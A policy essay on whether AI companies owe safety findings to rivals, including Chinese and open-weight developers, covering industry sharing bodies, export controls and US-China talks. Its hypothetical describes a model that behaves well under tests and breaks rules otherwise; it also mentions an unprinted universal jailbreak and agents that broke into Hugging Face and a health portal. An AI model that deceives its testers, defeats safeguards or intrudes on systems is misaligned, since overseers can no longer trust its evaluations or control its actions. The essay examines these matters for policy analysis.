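# Whether AI developers owe safety findings to foreign, adversary-state and open-weight rivals

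## The findings, the duty to share them, and the developers in question

Companies that build advanced AI models also study how those models can cause harm. They learn things that other developers may not know, such as that a training method produces deceptive models or that a safeguard fails. Many people think a company should share some of this knowledge, even with its competitors. People disagree about how far that duty extends, especially when the competitor works under a government that the company's own government treats as a strategic adversary, or when it lets anyone download and alter its models. In 2026 the dispute is mostly about what American companies should tell Chinese ones. The same question arises in a milder form with small firms and firms in allied countries.

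"Sharing safety information" can refer to several acts and several kinds of information. A person may reasonably favour publishing one finding and keeping another secret, or think a company should answer a rival's question honestly without thinking it must contact the rival first.

### Four kinds of finding

A *safety finding* is anything a developer learns that is relevant to preventing serious harm from AI. There are four kinds, each illustrated here with an example from an imaginary American company.

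A *warning* is a report that a practice or a model is dangerous, without the means to exploit or fix the danger. Suppose the company trains a model by rewarding it whenever automated checks find nothing wrong with its work. Its staff later discover that the model has learned to tell the checks apart from ordinary use. It follows its rules when a task looks like a test and breaks them otherwise. The *deception warning* is a report in which the company tells other developers only that this training practice made a model deceive its testers.

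A *repair* is a method that removes or reduces a danger. After some months of work, the company finds that the deception disappears if it changes the reward and adds a second round of training on records of ordinary use. This method, the deception repair, is *dual-use*, meaning it serves both safety and the growth of capability or power. Customers pay for a model that no longer cheats on its checks because its work is more reliable.

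A *test* is a procedure or question set that measures whether a model has a dangerous ability or tendency. The company's biologists write three hundred questions on pathogen design, with an answer key, to find out whether a model could help someone make a virus more dangerous. A rival could use this pathogen test to examine its own model before release, but one with other aims could train a model on the answers.

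A *vulnerability* is a specific weakness that lets someone defeat a model's safeguards, meaning the training and filters that lead it to refuse harmful requests. The company's staff find a short passage of text that gets the model to comply with nearly any request when pasted in front of it. They try the passage on other companies' models, and it works on most of them. Anyone who reads the passage can use it immediately.

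These kinds of findings overlap, because a skilled reader can often infer a flaw from its repair. Ordinary software already has this problem. The research institute Epoch AI keeps a running list of studies, *Open-weight models*, which includes an October 2026 experiment with GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese firm Z.ai. The researchers gave the model security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but had not yet reached users. For six releases of the browser, it turned the fixes into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. A developer that intends to share only a repair may therefore also reveal the vulnerability.

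### What a duty to share would require

The least demanding version is a duty not to conceal. Under it, a company may not deny a finding, make public claims that the finding contradicts, or stop its staff from speaking about it, but it need not volunteer the finding to anyone. The imaginary company would break this duty if it discovered the deception and then assured customers that its training method was sound. Silence is a harder case, because it misleads only people who had reason to expect to be told.

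A duty to publish goes further, because it requires the company to put the finding where anyone can read it. A Chinese laboratory can read a published warning about deception on the same day Google can. Keeping a finding from Chinese developers therefore means keeping it out of the open literature, which also keeps it from academics, small firms and allied governments who have no other way to learn of it.

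A duty to notify requires the company to get the finding to a particular developer, and to someone there who can act on it. Publishing a paper does not guarantee this, because the engineers who most need it may never read it. The company can instead notify developers privately, describing the safeguard bypass to each affected firm without publishing the passage itself. It then has to decide whether to tell each rival.

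Events at the end of 2026 illustrate the difference between notifying a few parties and telling everyone. They concerned encryption rather than an AI model's safeguards, but the choices were of the same kind. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, had used unreleased models to study lattice cryptography, a family of methods that should protect data even against quantum computers. One result was an algorithm that in theory solves some of the mathematical problems behind two encryption standards faster than earlier methods, though only for keys far larger than anyone uses. Mediafax's *AI-ul Anthropic a descoperit o metodă de atac asupra criptării viitorului* reprints the company's statement of 30 November. Anthropic had first sent drafts to a group of outside cryptographers and to the US government, and then published the most important papers in full.

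Two days later the US National Security Agency announced that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption systems in use. This time organisations everywhere were warned to upgrade, but only a small circle learned the particulars. In ABC News' *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026), the head of the internet company Cloudflare confirms that his firm was briefed, calls the matter a big deal and says he cannot give all the details yet.

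### Whom a developer tells and whom it owes

A carmaker discovers that a brake part fails in the cold and that a competitor uses the same part. It warns the competitor, because only the competitor can recall those cars. Most people would say the carmaker owes it to the drivers to give that warning.

AI developers are in a similar position. An American company might tell a Chinese laboratory about the deception warning, but the claim to that warning may belong to the laboratory's users, people harmed by misuse of its model, and everyone within reach of a *loss of control*, in which an AI system acts against human direction and people cannot readily stop it. Many of those people live outside China. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, an article from a careers organisation that writes about AI risk, describes Chinese models as popular everywhere, including in the United States.

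It matters who holds the claim to safety findings, because a rival can lose its own claim through bad conduct. On 8 September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" of distillation (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Distillation is training one model on another's outputs, and owners object when it breaks their terms. China called the accusation groundless. If it is true, an American company might fairly say that it owes Moonshot no favours, but it could not say the same to a hospital or bank that a Moonshot model endangers, since neither copied anything.

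The claims of third parties can also weigh against sharing a finding with a rival. If a laboratory would leak the safeguard bypass or use it, telling that laboratory would harm the people the company hoped to protect. And a company that owes a finding to the public need not always tell the rival directly. It might instead tell a government, or one of the industry bodies through which some developers already exchange findings, and leave them to pass on the warning.

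### The developers

Developers differ first in the access they give to their models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, gives the usual definitions in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* A closed model's parameters, or weights, are private, and people can use the model only through an interface that the developer controls. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

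Closed American models lead the Intelligence Index, on which the firm Artificial Analysis compares models across many benchmarks. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 points in late November 2026, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, scored 47. Models from OpenAI, Google and Meta scored in between.

An *adversary-state developer* is one under the jurisdiction of a government that the sharer's own government treats as a strategic adversary. For the United States, the most important are Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) and Xiaomi. Alibaba and Xiaomi are large corporations with other businesses, while 80,000 Hours classes DeepSeek and Zhipu as startups. It also puts the combined revenue of China's six leading AI companies at about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. Qian's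 *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* reports that DeepSeek had roughly one-twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025.

Most of the leading Chinese firms release the weights of their best models, but American and French companies release open-weight models too. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that Moonshot, a Chinese firm, released its flagship in November. The French company Mistral released the weights of its Large 4 model at about the same time, as PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* notes, and Amazon (2026) released the weights of a model called Ergo on 1 December. Amazon's comparison of open models includes one from Meta. Epoch AI's database lists open-weight models from Google and OpenAI, whose strongest models are closed.

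| Developer | Home | Closed models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | Claude Fable 5.2 | |
| OpenAI | United States | GPT-6 Astra | gpt-oss-120b |
| Google | United States | Gemini series | Gemma 4 |
| Meta | United States | Muse Spark | Muse Spark Open |
| Amazon | United States | | Ergo |
| Mistral | France | | Large 4 |
| Moonshot | China | | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
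| Z.ai | China | | GLM-5.3 |
| DeepSeek | China | | V4-Pro |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen 4 (larger version) | Qwen3.8-Max |

*Examples only; several of these firms have other models.*

Alibaba's row shows how quickly a firm can change categories. From January 2025 it kept its most capable line of models closed. In August 2026 it opened the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, a change of strategy described in *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, but by late November it was again offering its larger Qwen 4 only through its own interface. "Open-weight" describes a model rather than a developer, so a company that decides whom to notify based on last year's releases may decide wrongly.

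Small startups are harder to classify. Some train modest models of their own. Others can retrain a strong open-weight model, so a firm of ten people can be the developer of a near-frontier model. It is therefore hard to judge from a firm's size how much harm its model could do, although a small firm is much less likely to have someone with time to read a safety report.

### How far behind the frontier

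Researchers usually measure how far one group of developers trails another by taking a model from the trailing group, finding the first model from the leading group that scored at least as well, and counting the time between the two releases. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this with an index from Artificial Analysis that keeps a common scale over time. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December Kimi still led the open models, but the lag had grown to 93 days simply because time had passed, so any such figure should be reported with its date.

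| Source | Date | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Open and closed models, general ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Open and closed models, general ability | About 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Open and closed models, cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Open and closed models, cyber ability | 6 to 7 months |
| 80,000 Hours | December 2026 | Chinese and American models, many tests | About 6½ months |
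| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models, general ability | 93 days |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Amazon Ergo and closed models, general ability | 177 days |

Cyber tests mostly show a wider gap than general indexes do. On AISI's 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On AISI's longer exercises, including a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer long exercises. In 2025 AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months, so the gap had narrowed by July.

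The gap may have stopped narrowing. AISI cautioned that its figures could not predict whether open models would match the large jump in cyber ability that two closed models made in April 2026. Epoch AI's later figure is at the upper end of AISI's range, but the two figures come from different tests and do not form a trend. The Decoder reports that AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3 together and found it well behind the leading US models on offensive cyber tasks. Tom's Hardware suggests that tighter US chip controls and better defences against distillation could lengthen the Chinese lag to nine months, though this is a projection rather than a measured figure.

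All of these counts start from public releases. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and a company is likely to make its most worrying discoveries there. The gap between a finding at the frontier and a rival's ability to build a comparable model could therefore be longer than the table indicates, which would leave more time for a useful warning.

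How much the lag matters depends on the finding. A rival whose model is six months behind has perhaps six months before that model would produce the same result on the pathogen test as the frontier model did. The deception warning could be urgent sooner, since a weaker laboratory may already be using the same training practice. The lag hardly matters for the safeguard bypass, which works on the models people are using now.

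## Who receives safety information now, and what the law allows

An American company that discovers a safeguard bypass can tell the other large American developers through an industry body. It can also tell the US government, which agreed with China's government in September 2026 to set up a channel for serious AI incidents. Chinese developers have almost no part in these arrangements, but they can read whatever the company publishes, and US export law treats publication quite differently from a private message.

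| Arrangement | Who takes part | China's place |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | No Chinese member |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 20 companies | Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI signed |
| Paris call for AI safety and security | 6 governments and 10 companies | The government has not signed |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Founded by 9 countries and the European Union | Not a founder |
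| US–China incident channel | The two governments | One of the two parties |

### The Frontier Model Forum

The industry body is the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that large AI developers launched in July 2023 and fund. Its executive director told a House subcommittee in June that all six members had joined its information-sharing agreement (Meserole 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). All six are American, and neither Mistral nor any Chinese laboratory is a member.

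The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* lists no nationality requirement. A firm must have the expertise and resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale. It must publicly acknowledge the risks, publish guidelines for managing them, and have a review process that can delay or stop a release. It must also support outside safety research and help fund the Forum's work for at least three years, which rules out most small firms. A large Chinese laboratory might meet the technical condition, but antitrust and export law would complicate its membership.

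The members signed their agreement in March 2025. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, only members may take part, and the agreement covers three categories of information:

- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) and data poisoning (corrupting what a model learns from);
- threats, meaning attempts to tamper with models or gain unauthorised access to them, including who the attackers might be;
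- "capabilities of concern", such as an ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or to act autonomously.

The safeguard bypass clearly belongs in the first category, and a worrying result on the pathogen test belongs in the last. The deception warning is harder to place. The agreement covers flaws that compromise a model's "intended functionality", and a model that deceives its testers has such a flaw, but all of the Forum's examples are attacks by outsiders. The categories also describe dangers rather than remedies, so they may not cover the deception repair.

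Frontier Model Forum members may use what they receive only for safety and security. The Forum's May 2026 issue brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, lists nine permitted uses, including evaluating models, strengthening safeguards and training models to close known safety gaps. This limit would be hard to apply to a dual-use finding such as the deception repair.

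The agreement allows members to share findings but does not oblige them to. Outsiders have little way of knowing how much members share. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), part of an advocacy group's assessment of AI companies, called the details of the agreement's implementation and use unclear. Three months later the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared information in all three categories, including collections of jailbreaks, and had used the arrangement to develop evaluation datasets for cyber and biological risks. It gave no figures or specific cases. Both the update and the Forum's later statement that sharing had improved security at member firms are the Forum's accounts of its own work.

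When Anthropic published several jailbreaks, the Frontier Model Forum helped notify researchers at other firms, who might otherwise have missed them.

In February 2026 the Forum planned a trial of sharing with non-members, "starting with other frontier AI companies", and in May it still described this expansion as work in progress. It has not named the companies.

### Governments and their institutes

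American developers can also take findings to their own government. Meserole testified that many already have voluntary channels for this, including the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a broader channel, an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center under the Department of Homeland Security, which would pass threat information among operators of American critical infrastructure. Banks, hospitals and power companies have long had similar centres, where competitors pool warnings about attacks.

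Meserole's testimony a year later suggests that the plan had not yet changed much for developers. He mentioned the established centres without naming the AI one. He asked policymakers to strengthen existing channels rather than create entirely new ones, and to give clear guidance on what security information companies can share under antitrust and export-control law. If six large American companies with good lawyers want that guidance for exchanges within their own industry, a company considering writing to a Chinese laboratory has more reason to hesitate.

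Governments exchange methods through a network of AI safety institutes, which are public bodies like Britain's AISI. Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States founded the network in November 2024. Its members have run joint testing exercises, and in December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. China was not a founder. In February 2025 several Chinese institutions presented the China AI Safety and Development Association as their country's counterpart to the institutes, but this did not make China a member. The US government could therefore share the pathogen test with Britain or Japan through an established channel, but sending it to China would take a separate decision.

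### The Seoul commitments and the Paris call

Zhipu and fifteen other developers, including the leading American companies Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Four more developers joined later, two of them the Chinese firms MiniMax and 01.AI. The signatories promised to assess the severe risks of their models, decide in advance which risks would be intolerable, and publish a safety framework explaining this before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

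The commitments were much weaker on sharing. Companies agreed to "work toward information sharing" and to give "trusted actors, including their respective home governments" details too sensitive to publish. Under that wording, Anthropic would give such details to the US government and Zhipu would give them to the Chinese government, but neither company would owe the other any information.

Signatories have been uneven in keeping even their promise to publish safety policies. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies that had published such policies, none of them Chinese. The commitments include no penalty for missing the deadline.

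In November 2026 a smaller group made a pledge that deals with warnings more directly. In the "Paris call for AI safety and security", ten companies promised to permit some independent testing, provide early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and the Canadian developer Cohere among them. The governments of Canada, France, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain also signed. The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, although the call remains open to them. It is unclear how anyone would enforce the pledge.

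### The US–China incident channel

The only official arrangement that would connect the US and Chinese governments directly is still mostly a plan. The idea of an AI dialogue came up when President Trump met President Xi in Beijing in May 2026, but the two governments did not formalise it then. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met China's Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. Lim and Kok report that Bessent then announced the dialogue now existed. He added that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not explain how it would work.

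Trump and Xi endorsed the proposal days later in Washington. On 25 September the White House announced that they had agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports. The White House called the wider talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. China's foreign ministry called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and said another exchange would follow in November.

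Bessent gave the fullest American description in a speech on 10 November, shortly before a third Trump–Xi meeting in Shenzhen. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control. He also said they had agreed on a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents. The exchange on testing could include some of the tests, and perhaps some of the warnings, that developers now keep to themselves, while the alerts would concern things that had already gone wrong.

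A week later, the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or how either side should respond to an alert. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports these gaps and adds that China's public summary did not list the areas of work Bessent had described. It also cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that one country could mistake a technical accident for an attack unless both share criteria for giving notice and an understanding of how to respond.

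Paul Triolo, a technology-policy consultant, told the American broadcaster VOA that one likely trigger for an alert would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. This has already happened outside China. Agents built on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, and Australia later reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The imaginary company's discovery that a training method produces deception would not trigger an alert under either threshold, because nobody has yet come to harm.

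The largest gap is the role of companies, because neither government can pass on an incident it has not heard about. Triolo therefore thought both governments would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and technical staff to handle the reports. Lim and Kok likewise describe private-sector involvement as missing. They also note that earlier direct lines between the two countries have not always worked. In 1999, for example, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

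Xi and Trump met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The state newspaper Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) relays the Chinese account, in which Xi said that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination against AI safety risks and ensure that AI stays under human control. The White House had not released an account when Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* appeared shortly afterwards. Neither government had announced a threshold or a contact point, or reported a separate session of the dialogue, so it remains uncertain whether the promised November exchange took place. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had restricted Chinese firms' remote access to advanced American chips. Beijing objected, and the dispute may have made progress harder.

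### What counts as an export

A company that wants to share safety findings with a Chinese laboratory has to consult the Export Administration Regulations, which the US Commerce Department administers. The regulations cover goods, software and technology. They define technology as information necessary for the development, production or use of an item, or for tasks such as installing and repairing it. Emailing such information abroad or explaining it to someone there by telephone can be an export. Explaining it to a foreign national in the United States can also be an export, which the regulations call a deemed export.

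Some safety findings fit this definition better than others. The deception repair is a method for training a better model, so a cautious lawyer would probably treat it as technology. The deception warning is only a report that a practice went wrong. That information seems unnecessary for building anything, although a detailed account of the failed training run might count as technology. The pathogen test's answer key, which covers making viruses more dangerous, could contain biological technology that the regulations control separately. A safeguard bypass is text that defeats a product rather than a method for building one, and the regulations have no definition written for that case.

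Once technology is published, it falls outside the regulations, with a few exceptions that mostly concern encryption software and firearms. Under section 734.7, unclassified technology is "published" when the public can obtain it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". A paper on an open website qualifies, as does a talk at a conference that the public can attend. The exclusion depends on whether the information is available, not on who the author hopes will read it, so the company can put the deception repair on its website even if it knows that Zhipu's engineers will read it.

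The exclusion also covers some sharing before publication. An author who intends to publish a manuscript may send it to foreign co-authors, journal editors and reviewers, or the organisers of an open conference. A company that privately sends a rival a report it does not plan to publish cannot rely on this provision.

If the company has not published the information, the next question is whether it is on the Commerce Control List. The list gives the reasons for controlling each sensitive item, which determine the countries it can be sent to without a licence. Most knowledge about training AI models is not on the list. In January 2025 the Commerce Department added the weights of the most capable closed models, but not published weights. In May it announced that it would rescind the rule. American companies can usually send unlisted technology to a firm in France or Japan without a licence,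 and often to a firm in China as well. The main exceptions depend on who the recipient is and what it intends to do with the technology.

### Zhipu and the Entity List

The Entity List names organisations to which American companies may not send certain items without a licence. Commerce added Zhipu and several of its subsidiaries in January 2025, saying they had helped modernise China's military through advanced AI research. Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis. Zhipu's listing covers every item subject to the regulations, including technology too ordinary to appear on the Control List, and Commerce refuses licence applications by default.

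Suppose the company's bypass also works on GLM-5.3, the Zhipu model that turned browser fixes into attacks. The company can write privately to Google and Mistral, describing the weakness and how it repaired its own model. It would probably need a licence to send Zhipu the part about the repair. The Commerce Department can take up to ninety days to decide an application, or longer if agencies disagree, and the bypass would keep working in the meantime. A wilful violation can bring up to twenty years in prison, so a company's lawyers are likely to advise against sending the letter even where it might be lawful.

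Since 2021 the regulations have exempted "vulnerability disclosure", meaning reports to those responsible for fixing a software flaw, from the listed controls on technology for intrusion software. The exemption removes one reason for needing a licence, but it does not take the recipient off the Entity List, so it is of little help to a company writing to Zhipu. The sender would also have to consider that Chinese rules require firms to report software flaws to the Chinese government.

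Other Chinese developers may be easier to reach. A company can often send unlisted, unpublished technology without a licence to a Chinese firm that is not on the Entity List, provided the company has no reason to think the technology will serve a military or other prohibited purpose. An American company may therefore be free to explain its repair to one Beijing laboratory but need a licence to explain it to another with the same defect. Commerce can add a firm to the list at any time, so lawyers would have to check the list before each message.

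### The controls on Mythos and Fable

Commerce can also restrict a particular American company's models almost overnight, without issuing a general rule. On 12 June 2026 it sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a single company. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Commerce relied on its power over emerging technologies and on a section of the export regulations about military intelligence, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. Its stated concern was that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, according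 to Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (2026), which cites Reuters.

To comply, Anthropic switched off both models for every customer, including Americans, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported the next day. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed ways to check users' nationality, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

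A safety finding had prompted this. The government said that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak that gave Fable, the version with extra safeguards, the abilities of Mythos. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) identifies the partner as Amazon, which belongs to the Frontier Model Forum along with Anthropic. Anthropic replied that the jailbreaks were simple and that other publicly available models had similar ones. Whoever was right about the danger, Anthropic lost the model's customers because a vulnerability was reported to the government. The Frontier Model Forum had warned a month earlier that information sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear regulatory penalties or competitive harm. The events of June made that fear easier to understand, even among American companies.

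Commerce let selected organisations use Mythos again in late June. On 30 June it withdrew the licence requirement for both models, which had been in force for eighteen days. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the withdrawal letter, which also lifted the requirement for deemed exports. In return, Anthropic accepted new duties to its own government. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to detect and address security risks, work with officials on releases and inform them of any malicious activity. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes these terms, which mention no other developer.

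The order covered the models and access to them, but did not ban discussion of their dangers. While it was in force, Anthropic could still have published a warning about Mythos for anyone to read, including Chinese engineers, but its foreign staff could not use the models to look for such dangers without a licence. The episode also shows that the current lack of a general rule gives a company only limited assurance, since Commerce could send a similar letter next month about another model or, perhaps, an unpublished training method.

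### Telling everyone, or leaving one firm out

Export law can therefore permit an American company to publish something that it may not tell Zhipu alone. By publishing the deception repair, the company can lawfully help a Chinese rival, though it also helps every other rival. Publishing is a much less satisfactory option for the safeguard bypass, because criminals can see it too. But if the company privately notifies the other affected developers and leaves Zhipu out, people who use Zhipu's model or are harmed by it stay exposed.

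The company still has some intermediate options. It could publish a warning that a type of safeguard fails, but leave out the text that defeats it. It could ask Commerce for a licence or for an advisory opinion on whether it needs one. It might also ask the US government to pass the message on, though the incident channel has no announced procedure for that.

Commerce could also write an exception for safety findings, as it did for work on technical standards. American engineers had begun to avoid standards meetings that Huawei and other listed firms attended, because they feared that an ordinary discussion might count as an unlicensed export. In 2022 Commerce allowed them to share certain less sensitive technology with listed firms while developing standards, and in 2024 it widened the permission. An exception for safety findings would have to define which findings qualify, and dual-use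 repairs would be the hardest to classify.

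## The case for telling every developer, strategic adversaries included

Some scientists and policy analysts think knowledge about keeping advanced AI under control should be shared with every developer, including those in China. Their practical argument is that harm from AI accidents can cross borders, so an American company that helps a Chinese laboratory avoid an accident also protects Americans. A moral argument is that people in grave danger are owed a warning wherever they live.

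### What supporters propose

The best-known statement of this view came from a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists in Venice in September 2024, part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), lists the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao among the participants. Tang Jie, the chief scientist of Zhipu, signed the statement four months before the US Commerce Department put his company on the Entity List.

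IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) warns that loss of control or malicious use of AI could be catastrophic for all of humanity. Because the risks are global, it calls on the world to recognise AI safety as a global public good and asks states to make it an area of cooperation "distinct from broader geostrategic competition" over AI capabilities. It proposes that national authorities agree on how to register models, report incidents and prepare for emergencies.

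The signatories direct most of these requests to governments and do not claim that Anthropic owes its findings to Zhipu. They come closest to proposing a personal duty when they suggest that states could require engineers to protect the public interest, as doctors and lawyers must. An engineer with that duty could hardly keep quiet about the deception warning, but telling a regulator might be enough.

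A more specific proposal appeared in September 2026, shortly before that month's talks between Washington and Beijing. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urges both countries to publish their latest research on alignment (getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend) and control (keeping it within limits that people set). It argues that better alignment and control techniques give no country or company a lasting competitive advantage, and that keeping the best technique secret only makes it more likely that someone else will build a model nobody can control.

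The analysts limit the proposal to alignment and control, and say American companies have every right to guard their other technology against Chinese attempts to obtain it. Under this proposal, the imaginary company would publish the deception warning and the deception repair. The pathogen test and the safeguard bypass don't fit the proposal well, because the test measures what a model knows about biology and the bypass helps people misuse a model. For urgent dangers, the analysts want a direct line between the American and Chinese governments, which could be used to warn privately about the bypass.

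*What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, a 2026 column in The Korea Times, also calls for direct channels between American and Chinese companies and researchers. It cites a count of nearly 1,000 large language models in China. A company would have to contact many Chinese developers to notify them all privately, which is one reason supporters tend to favour publication.

### Whether a safety finding is a public good

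"Global public good" has a technical meaning in economics. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a March 2025 paper by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, considers how well AI safety fits that definition. Its sixteen authors include researchers at Oxford, the Carnegie Endowment and two Chinese universities. They recommend no particular policy.

Economists call a good *rival* if one person's use leaves less for others, and *excludable* if its owner can stop other people from using it. An oil field is both. Fish in the open ocean are rival, but nobody can easily keep other boats away. A satellite network is a *club good*, because it can serve many members at once while its owner shuts out everyone else. A stable climate is a *public good*, because it is neither rival nor excludable.

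Safety findings are mostly non-rival. The deception warning is just as useful to Google after Zhipu has read it. The pathogen test is a partial exception, because it stops being a fair measure of a model once a developer has trained the model on the answers. If that model's outputs then enter other developers' training data, the test could become less useful to them too.

But findings are excludable as long as a company can keep them secret. Findings shared only among Frontier Model Forum members are a club good by this definition, and they become a public good when somebody publishes them.

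The reduction in danger, by contrast, can't be withheld from anyone. If every developer adopts the deception repair and the risk of a global catastrophe falls, it falls for people in Ohio and Sichuan alike, whoever paid for the research. Blomquist and colleagues similarly distinguish a public good from the tools that help provide it, some of which their owners can withhold. A safety finding is therefore an excludable means of providing a public good. A company that withholds the finding from a rival is still exposed to the accident that the finding would have prevented.

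This reasoning covers only harms that cross borders. If a model misreads X-rays in a hospital in Chengdu, Americans lose little by staying silent about the flaw, whatever they may owe the patients. They have much more at stake if a model helps someone make a pathogen, or if an autonomous agent spreads between computers.

Public goods also attract too little investment, because the company that does the research bears the whole cost while everyone shares the benefit. Blomquist and colleagues warn that expecting companies to share their findings could discourage them from doing safety research at all. The Venice signatories propose to cover part of the cost through global funds for independent research, which would grow to a significant fraction of the world's spending on AI research and development. The version of their statement printed in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* (Gardels, 2024)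 sets the target at a third.

Calling safety a public good also leaves open who should provide it. Blomquist and colleagues worry that the phrase could dilute the responsibility of the few companies and governments that create most of the risk.

Chinese scholars use the same vocabulary in *AI Safety as Global Public Goods*, a report that appeared at the World AI Conference in Shanghai two months before the Venice meeting. As Blomquist and colleagues describe it, the report deals more with shared methods of governance than with technical findings, so it only indirectly supports telling rivals about a flaw in a training method.

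### Best efforts and weakest links

How much one careless developer matters depends on how developers' efforts combine. Economists traditionally assumed that the supply of a public good was the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described a best-shot rule, under which only the largest contribution counts, and a weakest-link rule, under which only the smallest does. If the farmers on a low-lying island each build a stretch of sea wall, for example, the lowest stretch determines whether the island floods.

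In his 2007 book *Why cooperate?*, Barrett applied the distinction to countries. He defines weakest-link goods as those that "depend on the states that contribute the least". The examples of his categories below come from Anomaly (2009), in *Book Review*, and the AI examples from Blomquist and colleagues.

| Rule | What determines the supply | Barrett's category, with an example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
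| Best shot | The largest contribution | Deflecting an asteroid | A breakthrough in proving that a system is safe |
| Sum of efforts | All contributions together | Protecting the ozone layer | Standards for assessing safety |
| Weakest link | The smallest contribution | Eradicating polio | Basic safety capacity wherever firms build or deploy AI |

Safety findings have to be discovered and then applied, and the two stages follow different rules. Only one laboratory has to discover the deception repair, so discovery follows the best-shot rule. But every laboratory that uses the faulty training method has to apply the repair, which is closer to the weakest-link rule. A company that discovers the repair but doesn't share it has completed only the first stage.

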